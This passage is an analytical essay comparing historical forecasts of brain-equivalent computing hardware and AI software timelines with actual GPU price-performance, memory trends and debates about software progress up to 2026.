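Kurzweil could combine a high brain estimate with an early date because he expected progress to keep accelerating. His 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each stage of progress produces better methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. He found that the computing a dollar buys doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2008. The essay forecast that the price of a brain's worth of computing would fall from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, halving every ten months. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end around 2019, but he thought that chips with thousands of layers, carbon nanotubes or other designs would continue the growth.

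Kurzweil's date of 2020 already required unusually fast growth when he published it. *Early retirement*, a Foresight Institute blog post that compares his forecast with Moravec's, put the cheapest computing at the time at $2,500 for 10¹² operations a second, using graphics chips. At that price, $1,000 bought 4 × 10¹¹ operations a second, 1/50,000 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. To reach his estimate by 2020, the computing that $1,000 could buy would have had to double about every nine months.

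The Foresight post nevertheless agreed with Kurzweil on the hardware, because it used a much lower brain estimate. It treated Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a reasonable upper bound and suggested that 10¹³ might be enough. At those estimates, the hardware already cost between $25,000 and $250,000. The post forecast that the price would fall to a few hundred or at most a few thousand dollars by 2020, which requires only the usual doubling every 18 to 24 months. It also noted that Moravec was writing about mobile robots, which have to carry their computer and its batteries, a constraint that doesn't apply to a computer in an office.

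Kurzweil's forecasts for later decades are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page-referenced summary of his 2005 book, reports that he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. In the 2008 article, he expected the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains by 2029, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. The 2008 forecast is for 200 times as much computing, a few years earlier.

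Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed from 10¹⁶ calculations a second in *The Singularity Is Near* to 10¹⁴ in its 2024 sequel. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the sequel by a blogger who worked on making software faster, noted the change. The reviewer calculated from the book's price chart that computing power per dollar had doubled every 18.4 months over 80 years. At that rate, lowering the estimate a hundredfold moves the hardware date about ten years earlier.

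Whether Kurzweil's forecast came true also depends on which estimate is used. In an interview about the book on the radio programme Science Friday, he gave the latest price-performance as 135 billion calculations a second per dollar. At that rate, a thousand dollars would buy 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, just above his new, lower estimate but less than 1% of the 2 × 10¹⁶ on which he had based his date of 2020. A private person may not be able to buy hardware at that price, because the last two points on his chart are for chips that, as the reviewer pointed out, Google leases but does not sell.

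### Hardware as cheap as a worker

Grace questioned why Moravec's human-like machines would have to cost as little as $1,000 to make economic sense. A $1,000 machine that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour, and an employer could pay several hundred times as much and still save money. She expected someone to build a human-level AI by the time its hardware cost about $1 million. At her rate of price decline, the hardware would reach that price a little over a decade before it reached $1,000. Her objection is convincing for when companies would start using such machines, but $1,000 remains a sensible threshold for households because it is roughly what people pay for a computer.

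Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Grace calculated that equivalent hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Using Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for brain emulation, the date would be 2027 for a spiking network, 2043 for a model of each neuron's electrical state, and 2055 for a model that includes metabolism. These dates assume that price-performance improves tenfold every four years.

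Sandberg and Bostrom had made their own forecast for a project with $1 million to spend on hardware. Extending the price trend of supercomputers gave a date of 2019 for the spiking network and 2044 for the model with metabolism. The slower trend of ordinary computers gave 2042 and 2087. The choice of trend therefore moved the date by 23 years for the spiking network and 43 years for the model with metabolism.

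In 2017, AI Impacts worked through the question with a range for every input, using the formula T = log(H/C) / log(R):

- H, the price-performance required, is 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. This comes from a brain estimate of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and a budget of $2.6 million, the three-year cost of a human worker.
- C, what a dollar bought in 2017, is 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
- R, the yearly growth factor, is 1.16 to 1.78.

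The earliest date combines the lowest requirement with the cheapest hardware. A dollar then already bought 7.5 times as much computing as necessary, and at a growth factor of 1.16 it had passed the requirement 14 years before:

log(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 30 × 10⁹) / log(1.16) ≈ −14

The latest date combines the highest requirement with the most expensive hardware. A dollar then bought only one part in 433 of what was necessary:

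log(13 × 10¹⁰ / 0.3 × 10⁹) / log(1.16) ≈ 41

Both calculations use the slowest growth rate, because slower growth makes past dates earlier and future dates later. At the fastest rate, 1.78, the same inputs give a range from 3.5 years before 2017 to 10.5 years after it.

The extremes assume that every input is at one end of its range, which is unlikely. When AI Impacts used probability distributions instead, the range was −14 to 22 years. A much wider set of brain estimates gave −31 to 99 years. AI Impacts weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider one at 40%, and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. It said it was not confident in these figures.

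These probabilities don't apply to a home computer. For a $1,000 device to reach the same speed, price-performance has to improve 2,600-fold, which is 3.4 tenfold gains. AI Impacts found that a tenfold gain had taken about four years over the longer term but was taking 10 to 16 years at recent rates.

| Time for a tenfold gain | Extra wait from $2.6 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 14 years |
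| 10 years | 34 years |
| 16 years | 55 years |

Adding this wait to the AI Impacts range puts human-level home computers between the late 2020s and the early 2040s at the fastest rate, and between the late 2050s and the 2110s at the slowest. The forecast of a 75% chance of human-level hardware by 2040 would apply to the home at least 14 years later.

Kevin Drum's 2018 forecast is easy to misread in the same way. In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon*, he put the brain's computing power at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and expected affordable computers of that power in about a decade, around 2028. In a footnote, he explains that by "affordable" he means within reach of any AI researcher who wants one, and that he didn't expect people to have one on their desks. He wanted to know when tens of thousands of researchers could work with such machines, instead of the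 one or two hundred with enormous budgets.

Drum's price chart showed the cost of computing falling about sevenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months. But the chart covered only the chips, and he pointed out that a working machine also needs power supplies, cooling and connections between the chips, which raise the cost dramatically. At the same rate of decline, hardware that a researcher could buy for $100,000 would take about nine more years to fall to $1,000, reaching that price in the late 2030s.

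### When the forecasters expected the software

In 1998 Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do, so he did not treat software as a separate obstacle. He expected machines to match people within half a century, even in their strongest skills, such as movement and social interaction. In both versions of *Rise of the Robots* he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He thought it would be the last of four commercial generations, with the mental power of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Sales of each generation would help pay for the next. On his 2008 dates, the robot would arrive two to twelve years after home computers had the necessary power.

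Bostrom thought the software would require understanding the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. His "wild guess" was that researchers would reach that point by about 2012, but he did not say how long it would then take to build a working system.

Kurzweil kept to 2029 for human-level AI from his 1999 book onwards, and in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he still expected AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade. His standard in 2005 was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He argued that brain scanning and models of the brain were improving exponentially, so the software would be ready in time. AI Impacts objected that he never converted this progress into years, which leaves it unclear why the software should be ready by 2029 in particular.

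The Foresight post treated 2029 as an upper bound and expected the software sooner. Drum called software "almost certainly the gating item" and expected true AI in two or three decades, between 2038 and 2048. That is ten to twenty years after his date for the hardware.

The table gives each forecaster's dates, with a blank where they gave none. Where a forecast was a number of years, the date is the year of publication plus that number.

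| Forecast | Largest machines, or those of laboratories and firms | Home machines | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | About 2008 | 2020s | By about 2050 |
| Moravec, 1999 | | 2029–2039 | By 2040 |
| Moravec, 2008 version in Scientific American | | 2028–2038 | By 2040 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004–2008 for 10¹⁴ operations a second, 2015–2024 for 10¹⁷; AI laboratories up to ten years later | | About 2012, for the brain science only |
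| Kurzweil, 1999 | | 2019, at $4,000 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | | 2023 | |
| Kurzweil, 2008, in Scientific American | | About 2020 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | | | 2029 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2019–2044 or 2042–2087, at $1 million | | |
| Foresight Institute | | By 2020 | Before 2029 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 30% chance by 2017, 75% by 2040, at $2.6 million | | |
| Drum, 2018, in Mother Jones | About 2028, for any AI researcher | | 2038–2048 |

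## Has consumer hardware arrived on schedule?

Consumer hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed roughly when he expected, but it is far behind his estimate of the brain's memory. In January 2025, Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card that performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That matches his speed estimate, and it came in the 2020s, as he predicted in 1998. But the card has 32 gigabytes of memory, and he estimated that the brain has 100,000 gigabytes, about 3,000 times as much.

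### From processors to graphics cards

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil made their forecasts in the late 1990s, when the price-performance of computing was growing unusually fast. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that the economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2001 that price-performance had grown by around 80% a year since 1980, doubling every 14 months. In the 1960s and 1970s it had grown by less than 30% a year.

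Grace compared Moravec's price chart with actual prices in 2015. Extending the chart to that year gives about 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000, which she converted to $1 per billion FLOP/s. She estimated the actual price at $3, so hardware was less than two doublings behind the chart. She knew of no evidence that progress had slowed.

However, ordinary processors' clock speeds had already stopped rising around 2004, according to the blog Bayesian Investor, mostly because buyers began to care more about battery life and fan noise. Later gains came from doing more work in parallel, which helps only programs that can split up their work. Graphics cards took parallel work furthest, because drawing a picture means repeating the same calculation for many points. Neural networks also repeat simple calculations many times, and in the mid-2000s Nvidia's cards began to matter more for AI than ordinary processors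 did.

The cards were also much cheaper for the same speed. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) put the best value among them at about 3 cents per billion FLOP/s by 2017. A separate AI Impacts study put popular desktop processors at 71 cents or more and top supercomputers at around $3. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the card figure is a theoretical peak and the processor figure comes from a benchmark. Versions of that benchmark disagree by up to a factor of five, but the price gap is far larger.

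At 3 cents per GFLOP/s, $1,000 would have bought 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2017, spread over several cards. That exceeds the 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s Grace got when she converted Moravec's brain estimate.

### How fast has price-performance grown since?

Switching to graphics cards gave buyers a large one-time gain, but the cards then improved more slowly than computers had in the 1990s. Estimates of the rate differ widely, partly because researchers use different prices and number formats. Chips can do arithmetic faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, and neural networks usually tolerate the loss of precision.

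| Source | Hardware | Prices | Number format | Inflation adjustment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Graphics cards and similar chips, about 2011–2017 | Mostly launch prices | 32-bit | None stated | 3 to 5 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Graphics cards, 2011–2020 | Actual selling prices | 32-bit | Consumer prices, 2019 dollars | 5 years |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Graphics cards, 2015–2020 | Actual selling prices | 16-bit | Consumer prices, 2019 dollars | 3 years |
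| Epoch AI | 470 graphics cards, 2006–2021 | Prices from two earlier datasets | 32-bit | None stated | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 24 data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | Estimated purchase prices, weighted by spending | Speed multiplied by the number of bits | Consumer prices, 2025 dollars | 1.7 years |

All of these measurements except the last cover cards that private buyers could get. AI Impacts followed the cheapest hardware at each moment, leaving out the lowest prices as probable errors, while Epoch AI fitted a trend through all 470 cards. When Epoch AI counted only the best value each month, the doubling time rose to almost three years. Temporary shortages also affect selling prices. AI Impacts attributes a 2017 price rise to cryptocurrency miners buying cards, though leaving out that period barely changed its 32-bit trend.

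The latest figure, 1.7 years, is for chips that AI companies buy. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts for a quarter as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters that include one such jump are weak evidence for a long forecast. But the gain since 2016 is also large. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast on this measure as that year's P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation.

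The choice of price also matters. Epoch AI's latest series counts only the price of the chip or the module it sits on. An older Epoch AI series used one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, which includes the equipment that connects the chips. A home buyer likewise needs a computer to put the card in, which the RTX 5090's $1,999 price doesn't cover.

Gaming cards have improved much less on 32-bit arithmetic. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 gives about 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for each $1,000, only 1.6 times as much as the best-value cards of 2017, or about twice as much after inflation. This comparison slightly understates progress, because the top card is rarely the best value. Most of the improvement has been in arithmetic on shorter numbers. Nvidia advertises 3.352 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the card on 4-bit numbers, 32 times its 32-bit speed. Half of that figure depends on skipping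 zeros, which works only if at least half the numbers are zero. Without skipping, the card does about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

### What can a private buyer get?

The table compares four consumer devices from 2025 with Moravec's figure for the brain's memory. Prices are US launch prices. The specifications come from the makers, except for the phone's bandwidth, which is calculated from its processor's specifications.

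| Device | Launch price | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Moravec's 100 terabytes is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, graphics card | $1,999 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 3,100 times |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, desktop computer | $3,999 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 780 times |
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra, desktop computer | $3,999 | 96 GB | 819 GB/s | 1,040 times |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, phone | $1,299 | 12 GB | About 85 GB/s | 8,300 times |

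The RTX 5090 soon cost more than its launch price suggests. In August 2025, Epoch AI described it as a card for under $2,500.

The two desktop computers have more memory because their processor and graphics chip share one large pool. This memory is cheaper than a graphics card's but slower. The RTX 5090 can read its entire memory in about 0.018 seconds, while the DGX Spark takes almost 0.5 seconds. A buyer with $4,000 therefore has to choose between a machine that can hold a large model and one that can run a smaller model quickly.

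A solid-state drive would add terabytes of storage at a modest price. But even a fast one reads only about 14 gigabytes a second, less than a hundredth of the card's memory bandwidth, so it can't replace memory that a program has to read constantly.

Bandwidth also falls short of the brain, though by less than memory does. Carlsmith's estimates imply that the brain's synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. A program that had to read one byte per spike would need a bandwidth of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes a second. The RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1.8 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it is 6 to 560 times too slow. A program that didn't imitate individual synapses might need much less.

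### Why did speed outrun memory?

Moravec assumed a fixed ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS. If each floating-point operation counts as one instruction, the RTX 5090 has one megabyte for about every 3,300 MIPS.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared the growth of computing speed and memory on Nvidia's data-centre cards from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers and every 1.43 years for 16-bit ones, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth grew even more slowly, doubling about every four years across 47 chips from several makers.

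This is partly because designers found ways to speed up a chip's arithmetic without increasing its memory. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers. Each of the first tensor cores did 64 multiply-add operations per clock cycle, while an ordinary core did one. Shorter number formats increased the speed further. They also let the same memory hold more numbers, but only in proportion to the reduction in length. A memory chip holds eight times as many 4-bit numbers as 32-bit ones, while the RTX 5090 processes 4-bit numbers at least 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones.

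The main memory, by contrast, sits on separate chips, and every byte has to travel between them and the processor. In 2016 Nvidia widened this connection on its data-centre cards by adopting high-bandwidth memory. The fastest of the first cards to use it could read 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice as much as the best of the previous generation, but they held only 16 gigabytes, half as much as the largest older card. High-bandwidth memory is also expensive, and gaming cards still use cheaper memory.

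Price widens the gap for home buyers. On the data-centre cards that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, but memory per dollar grew by only 9 to 11%. At those rates, a $2,000 card would take another 75 to 93 years to reach Moravec's 100 terabytes. This isn't a forecast, since home computers can use cheaper types of memory and engineers may change how they build memory. But it shows how badly the assumption of a fixed ratio of memory to speed has failed. Even Nvidia's B300, the top data-centre chip of 2025, has only 270 gigabytes, 1/370 of Moravec's figure.

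### Peak speed and useful speed

The RTX 5090's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a theoretical peak, which makers calculate by adding up what all the chip's circuits could do if none ever had to wait. AI Impacts notes that real programs run slower, but suspects that the ratio of actual to peak speed stays about the same over time, in which case the growth trends are still valid. The growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed is a reason to doubt that the ratio is stable, since chips that wait for data cannot reach their peak, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out.

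A home computer usually has only one user, so an ordinary language model running on it uses each weight it reads for just one multiplication and one addition. With two-byte weights, that is one operation per byte. The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it performs at most about 1.8 × 10¹² useful operations a second, less than 2% of its peak. Data centres lose much less of their peak speed because they answer many users at once and use each weight they read for all of them.

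The 32-bit peak can also understate a card's speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks 32-bit speed, notes that AI training usually runs faster than its figures because it uses shorter numbers. The same applies to other jobs that do a lot of arithmetic for each byte, such as reading a long document before answering. Shorter weights also speed up producing the answer, because the card has fewer bytes to read, but bandwidth still limits the speed.

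### The memory shortage

Memory has also become more expensive since late 2025. AI data centres use high-bandwidth memory and large amounts of ordinary server memory, and manufacturers have shifted production towards these products. In October 2025 the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026.

Consumers soon felt the effects. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand of almost 30 years, and end shipments in February 2026. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 in December and to $205 in February. The four devices above may therefore cost more in late 2026 than they did at launch.

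Micron said in December 2025 that it expected memory supplies to remain tight beyond 2026. A shortage of a few years would hardly matter to forecasts that span decades, but it raises the price of memory, the component in which home computers are furthest behind.

### Which forecasts were right?

Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well on speed. He expected computers suitable for human-like robots in the 2020s, and a single gaming card reached the speed he specified in 2025, although at about twice his price of $1,000. His later forecasts, which moved the date to 2028 at the earliest, were less accurate for anyone willing to buy such a card. They may still prove right for a typical home computer, which has no $2,000 graphics card. The comparison also favours the card, because Moravec counted general-purpose instructions and a graphics card reaches its speed only on highly parallel work.

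The Foresight Institute's post correctly predicted that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second would cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars by 2020. AI Impacts found a 2017 price of 3 cents per billion operations a second, which puts the cost at $300 to $3,000.

Kurzweil's forecast failed on his original estimate of the brain's computing speed. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2020. According to AI Impacts, the lowest launch price for a given 32-bit speed had not fallen between 2017 and early 2020, so that speed would have cost about $600,000. In his 2024 book he used an estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which would have cost about $3,000, still three times his forecast.

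The next table compares the RTX 5090 with several estimates of the brain's computing power. The last column shows when a card at the same price would match each estimate at 32-bit precision, if price-performance doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years from 2025.

| Brain estimate | Operations per second | The card's 32-bit speed | The card's 4-bit speed | Date for a $2,000 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ | 10 times as fast | 170 times as fast | Already reached |
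| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | About equal | 17 times as fast | 2025 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 10 times too slow | 1.7 times as fast | 2030–2033 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 190 times too slow | 12 times too slow | 2038–2044 |
| Bostrom, and the high end of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 950 times too slow | 60 times too slow | 2042–2050 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 9,500 times too slow | 600 times too slow | 2047–2058 |

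These dates are probably too early for 32-bit arithmetic on gaming cards, which took over seven years to improve about twofold, but they may be too late if lower-precision arithmetic is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that a synapse stores 5 bits at most, so 4-bit arithmetic is not an absurd standard. A $2,000 card doing 4-bit arithmetic already exceeds the speed Carlsmith thought would more likely than not be enough.

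Moravec's forecast fails on memory whatever number format is used, because he stated the requirement in bytes. Even at a quarter of a bit per synapse, the lowest estimate that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, the memory required would be about 3 terabytes, roughly a hundred times what the card has. The card could meet only a much smaller requirement, such as Landauer's figure of under 200 megabytes for learned knowledge alone.

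## Why might the software take a decade or more longer?

Even Kurzweil, who gave some of the earliest dates for the hardware, expected the software about ten years later, as he wrote in *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Sceptics expected a much longer delay. They argued that nobody knew the necessary algorithms, that the brain becomes harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, and that large programs do not improve the way chips do. Bostrom, who was more hopeful, pointed out that a machine as fast as a brain would still have to learn what a person learns. These arguments all date from between 1987 and 2011, before language models became useful, so the AI systems of late 2026 are a fair test of them.

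### Discoveries do not follow a schedule

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence. They argued that faster computers only run existing programs faster. Human-level AI would need better programs, which they thought nobody could write without first understanding the foundations of human cognition. Science was "just scraping the surface" of this, according to the excerpt in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011).

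They also denied that anyone could predict when that understanding would come. In the passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they compared neuroscience with nuclear fusion and cancer research, where years of slow laboratory work alternate with sudden insights. Sometimes an insight forces scientists to reopen questions they thought they had settled. AI Impacts' summary of the essay, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, gives some of their examples from brain science, including neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganize itself) and long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of synapses through use).

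According to the same summary, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. They expected none to succeed by 2045. Duplicating a brain would take more than a good scan, because engineers would also need to know how the brain's parts behave. They were no more optimistic about building from scratch, because AI research was far from the goal and did not seem to be speeding up.

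Kurzweil replied that many unpredictable events can add up to a predictable trend. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas as a whole very precisely, even though nobody can foresee the path of a single molecule. Similarly, he argued, price-performance and capacity follow smooth curves even though nobody can predict the result of one research project. When a technology nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers work harder on its successor.

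Averaging over many projects can help predict hardware progress, because thousands of small improvements all add to price-performance or capacity. But those measures don't track progress in software. A human-level program might depend on one or two ideas that nobody has had yet, and an average over many projects can't predict when somebody will have a particular idea.

AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves gave no measured rate of progress for brain science or for AI. Without knowing how fast research is progressing and how much remains to be done, one can't conclude that researchers will miss a given date.

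Allen and Greaves's main premise has since failed for a wide range of tasks. Developers now build AI from scratch without a complete theory of how people think, by training language models on enormous amounts of text. In 2011 Allen and Greaves complained that AI programs could not use their knowledge outside a narrow subject. They gave the example of a medical diagnosis program that had detailed knowledge of the human body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance, which an ordinary chatbot in 2026 can do easily.

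Progress looks more irregular on some measures than on others. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). But on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Kurzweil's comparison with a gas would predict this pattern of sudden jumps on individual benchmarks and smooth growth in the combined score.

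Two years is a short record, though, and nobody knows what score on the index would correspond to human-level AI, or whether present methods can reach it. About half the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought AGI still requires a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, the objection that breakthroughs arrive unpredictably still applies.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves gave another reason to expect delay, which they called the "complexity brake". They argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in understanding the brain should therefore slow down as knowledge accumulates, whereas Kurzweil expected it to speed up.

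Kurzweil answered that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they feared, because the genome has to contain it. His argument combines figures from his replies to Allen and to Lanier:

- The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information.
- Much of it is repetition. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Without the repetition, about 23 million bytes remain.
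- The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or more than 4 million for every one of those bytes.
- The genome therefore cannot specify each connection. It must describe a modest number of patterns that the growing brain repeats many times, with some randomness, and that experience then adjusts.

Kurzweil took Allen to be claiming that every circuit is unique, in which case the design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. He thought the cortex instead consists of around a billion similar pattern-recognizing units. He granted that learning adds a lot of information, but pointed out that an AI system can learn too. His figure for the genome varied, and he put it at 30 to 100 million bytes in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. The argument works equally well with any of his figures.

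The biologist PZ Myers called the premise "utterly false" in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. In his view, the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, but no design of the brain. The brain takes shape as cells interact during development, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Myers concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get from the genome to a brain.

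Myers is right that nobody could build a brain from 23 million bytes alone. The genome works only inside a living cell, and a written design would have to specify much of what the cell's chemistry does. Kurzweil's limit also applies to the length of the design, not the time it takes to find it. Even a short design can be hard to find, just as a ten-character password can be hard to guess.

Still, the limit is a good argument against the idea that evolution designed every circuit separately. Kurzweil's plan also did not require growing a simulated brain. He told Allen he wanted to learn how types of neurons work and how groups of them connect, then use those principles to design better AI. In his reply to Lanier, he said engineers could replace clusters of neurons with programs that do the same job, often with much less computing.

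Progress in neuroscience has so far fit the complexity brake better than Kurzweil's optimism. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it an open question which biological details a brain model must include. But AI developers went ahead without an answer, so slow progress in neuroscience has not meant slow progress in AI.

The resulting systems partly resemble the brain that Kurzweil described. Developers write a fairly short program that sets up a network and trains it, and nearly all the information in the finished model comes from training. An 18-gigabyte model is almost 800 times his figure of 23 million bytes for the genome.

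### Programs do not improve as chips do

In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks predicted that no single invention of the next ten years would make programmers ten times as productive, or programs ten times as reliable or simple. He did not expect software performance ever to double every two years. He saw hardware as the exception, because its price-performance had improved a millionfold in 30 years, doubling every 18 months, and no other technology in history had improved that fast.

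Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come from the tools, and essential ones, which come from deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties include an awkward language or a long wait for results. Better tools remove only these, so if they take up half of a programmer's time, a perfect tool doubles productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths of the time. High-level languages, which let programmers ignore the details of the machine, had raised productivity at least fivefold. Brooks considered that the largest gain so far and expected later tools to achieve less, because fewer accidental difficulties remained.

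Essential difficulties also grow quickly with size. Engineers can enlarge many other products by repeating the same parts, but when two parts of a program are alike, a programmer merges them into one. A larger program therefore has more distinct parts, and its complexity grows faster than their number. Software also has to fit the arbitrary rules of the organizations and other programs it works with, and those rules keep changing.

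Brooks was writing about software in general, but Lanier made a similar complaint about forecasts of superhuman machines in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He accepted the hardware trend and thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. Hardware is on track so far. The RTX 5090 performs about 200,000 times as many operations a second as the 500-MIPS laptop that Moravec described in 1999, if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction.

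But Lanier saw a "reverse Moore's Law" in software, which seemed to get slower and more bloated as processors got faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. By 2000 he had a far better laptop, and the same job took all night. He gave several reasons:

- Many programs need more than twice as much work when the amount of data doubles.
- The parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slowest one holds up the rest. In his example, disks had grown faster than the connections to them.
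- Software is brittle, meaning that a small error can stop a whole program. Large programs also contain old code, and making new parts work with it takes more and more effort.
- Programmers work under time pressure and often choose shortcuts that make later changes harder.

Lanier also doubted that a program could escape these problems by improving itself. In the examples he knew, things that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, for example, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He concluded that faster chips would not overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

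In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that engineers would not have to program human intelligence connection by connection, because they would copy methods from hundreds of brain regions, and many of those methods organize themselves through learning. On growing workloads, he argued that the brain thinks in real time even though its connections are at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so methods that cope with problems of this size must exist.

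Language models support Kurzweil on learning, because nobody writes their weights by hand, although developers did not get the methods by copying brain regions one by one. Developers enlarge a model mostly by adding more layers of the same kind or making the layers wider, which is the kind of growth Brooks thought programs could not have. Learned models are also less brittle than conventional programs, which a misplaced comma can stop. A chatbot, for example, usually understands a misspelt question. But learned models are unreliable in a new way, because developers can't find a mistake in billions of weights and correct it as they would a faulty line of code.

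Brooks's argument is therefore a weak reason to expect a long software lag, but it has held up well for programming itself, even with AI writing much of the code. Brooks doubted that AI would transform programming because the hard part is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Even the gain in coding activity is less than threefold.

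The same division appears in research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and better models may do better, but these cases suggest that choosing what to build and judging the outcome were still harder for AI in mid-2026 than writing the code.

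### A brain-sized machine still has to learn

Bostrom proposed a machine that would learn as a child does. Besides fast hardware, it would need rules for learning, a suitable initial structure, and a rich supply of experience. He did not expect anyone to write a mind by hand, and he saw little promise in projects such as Cyc, whose team had been typing in facts and rules for over a decade.

Experience seemed the easiest to provide, since cameras, microphones and robot limbs already existed. Bostrom was also optimistic about the learning rules, because he thought the brain might use only two or three and that neuroscientists were close to finding them.

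Bostrom did not think that backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, would be enough. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. He wrote that it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training times rose dramatically beyond that. Backpropagation also requires the correct output for every example, and he could not see who would provide that outside a few specialized tasks.

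The initial structure worried him more. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn wiring, researchers would have to work out the results of millions of years of evolution piece by piece. But several findings suggested that the cortex begins as a flexible, general-purpose learner:

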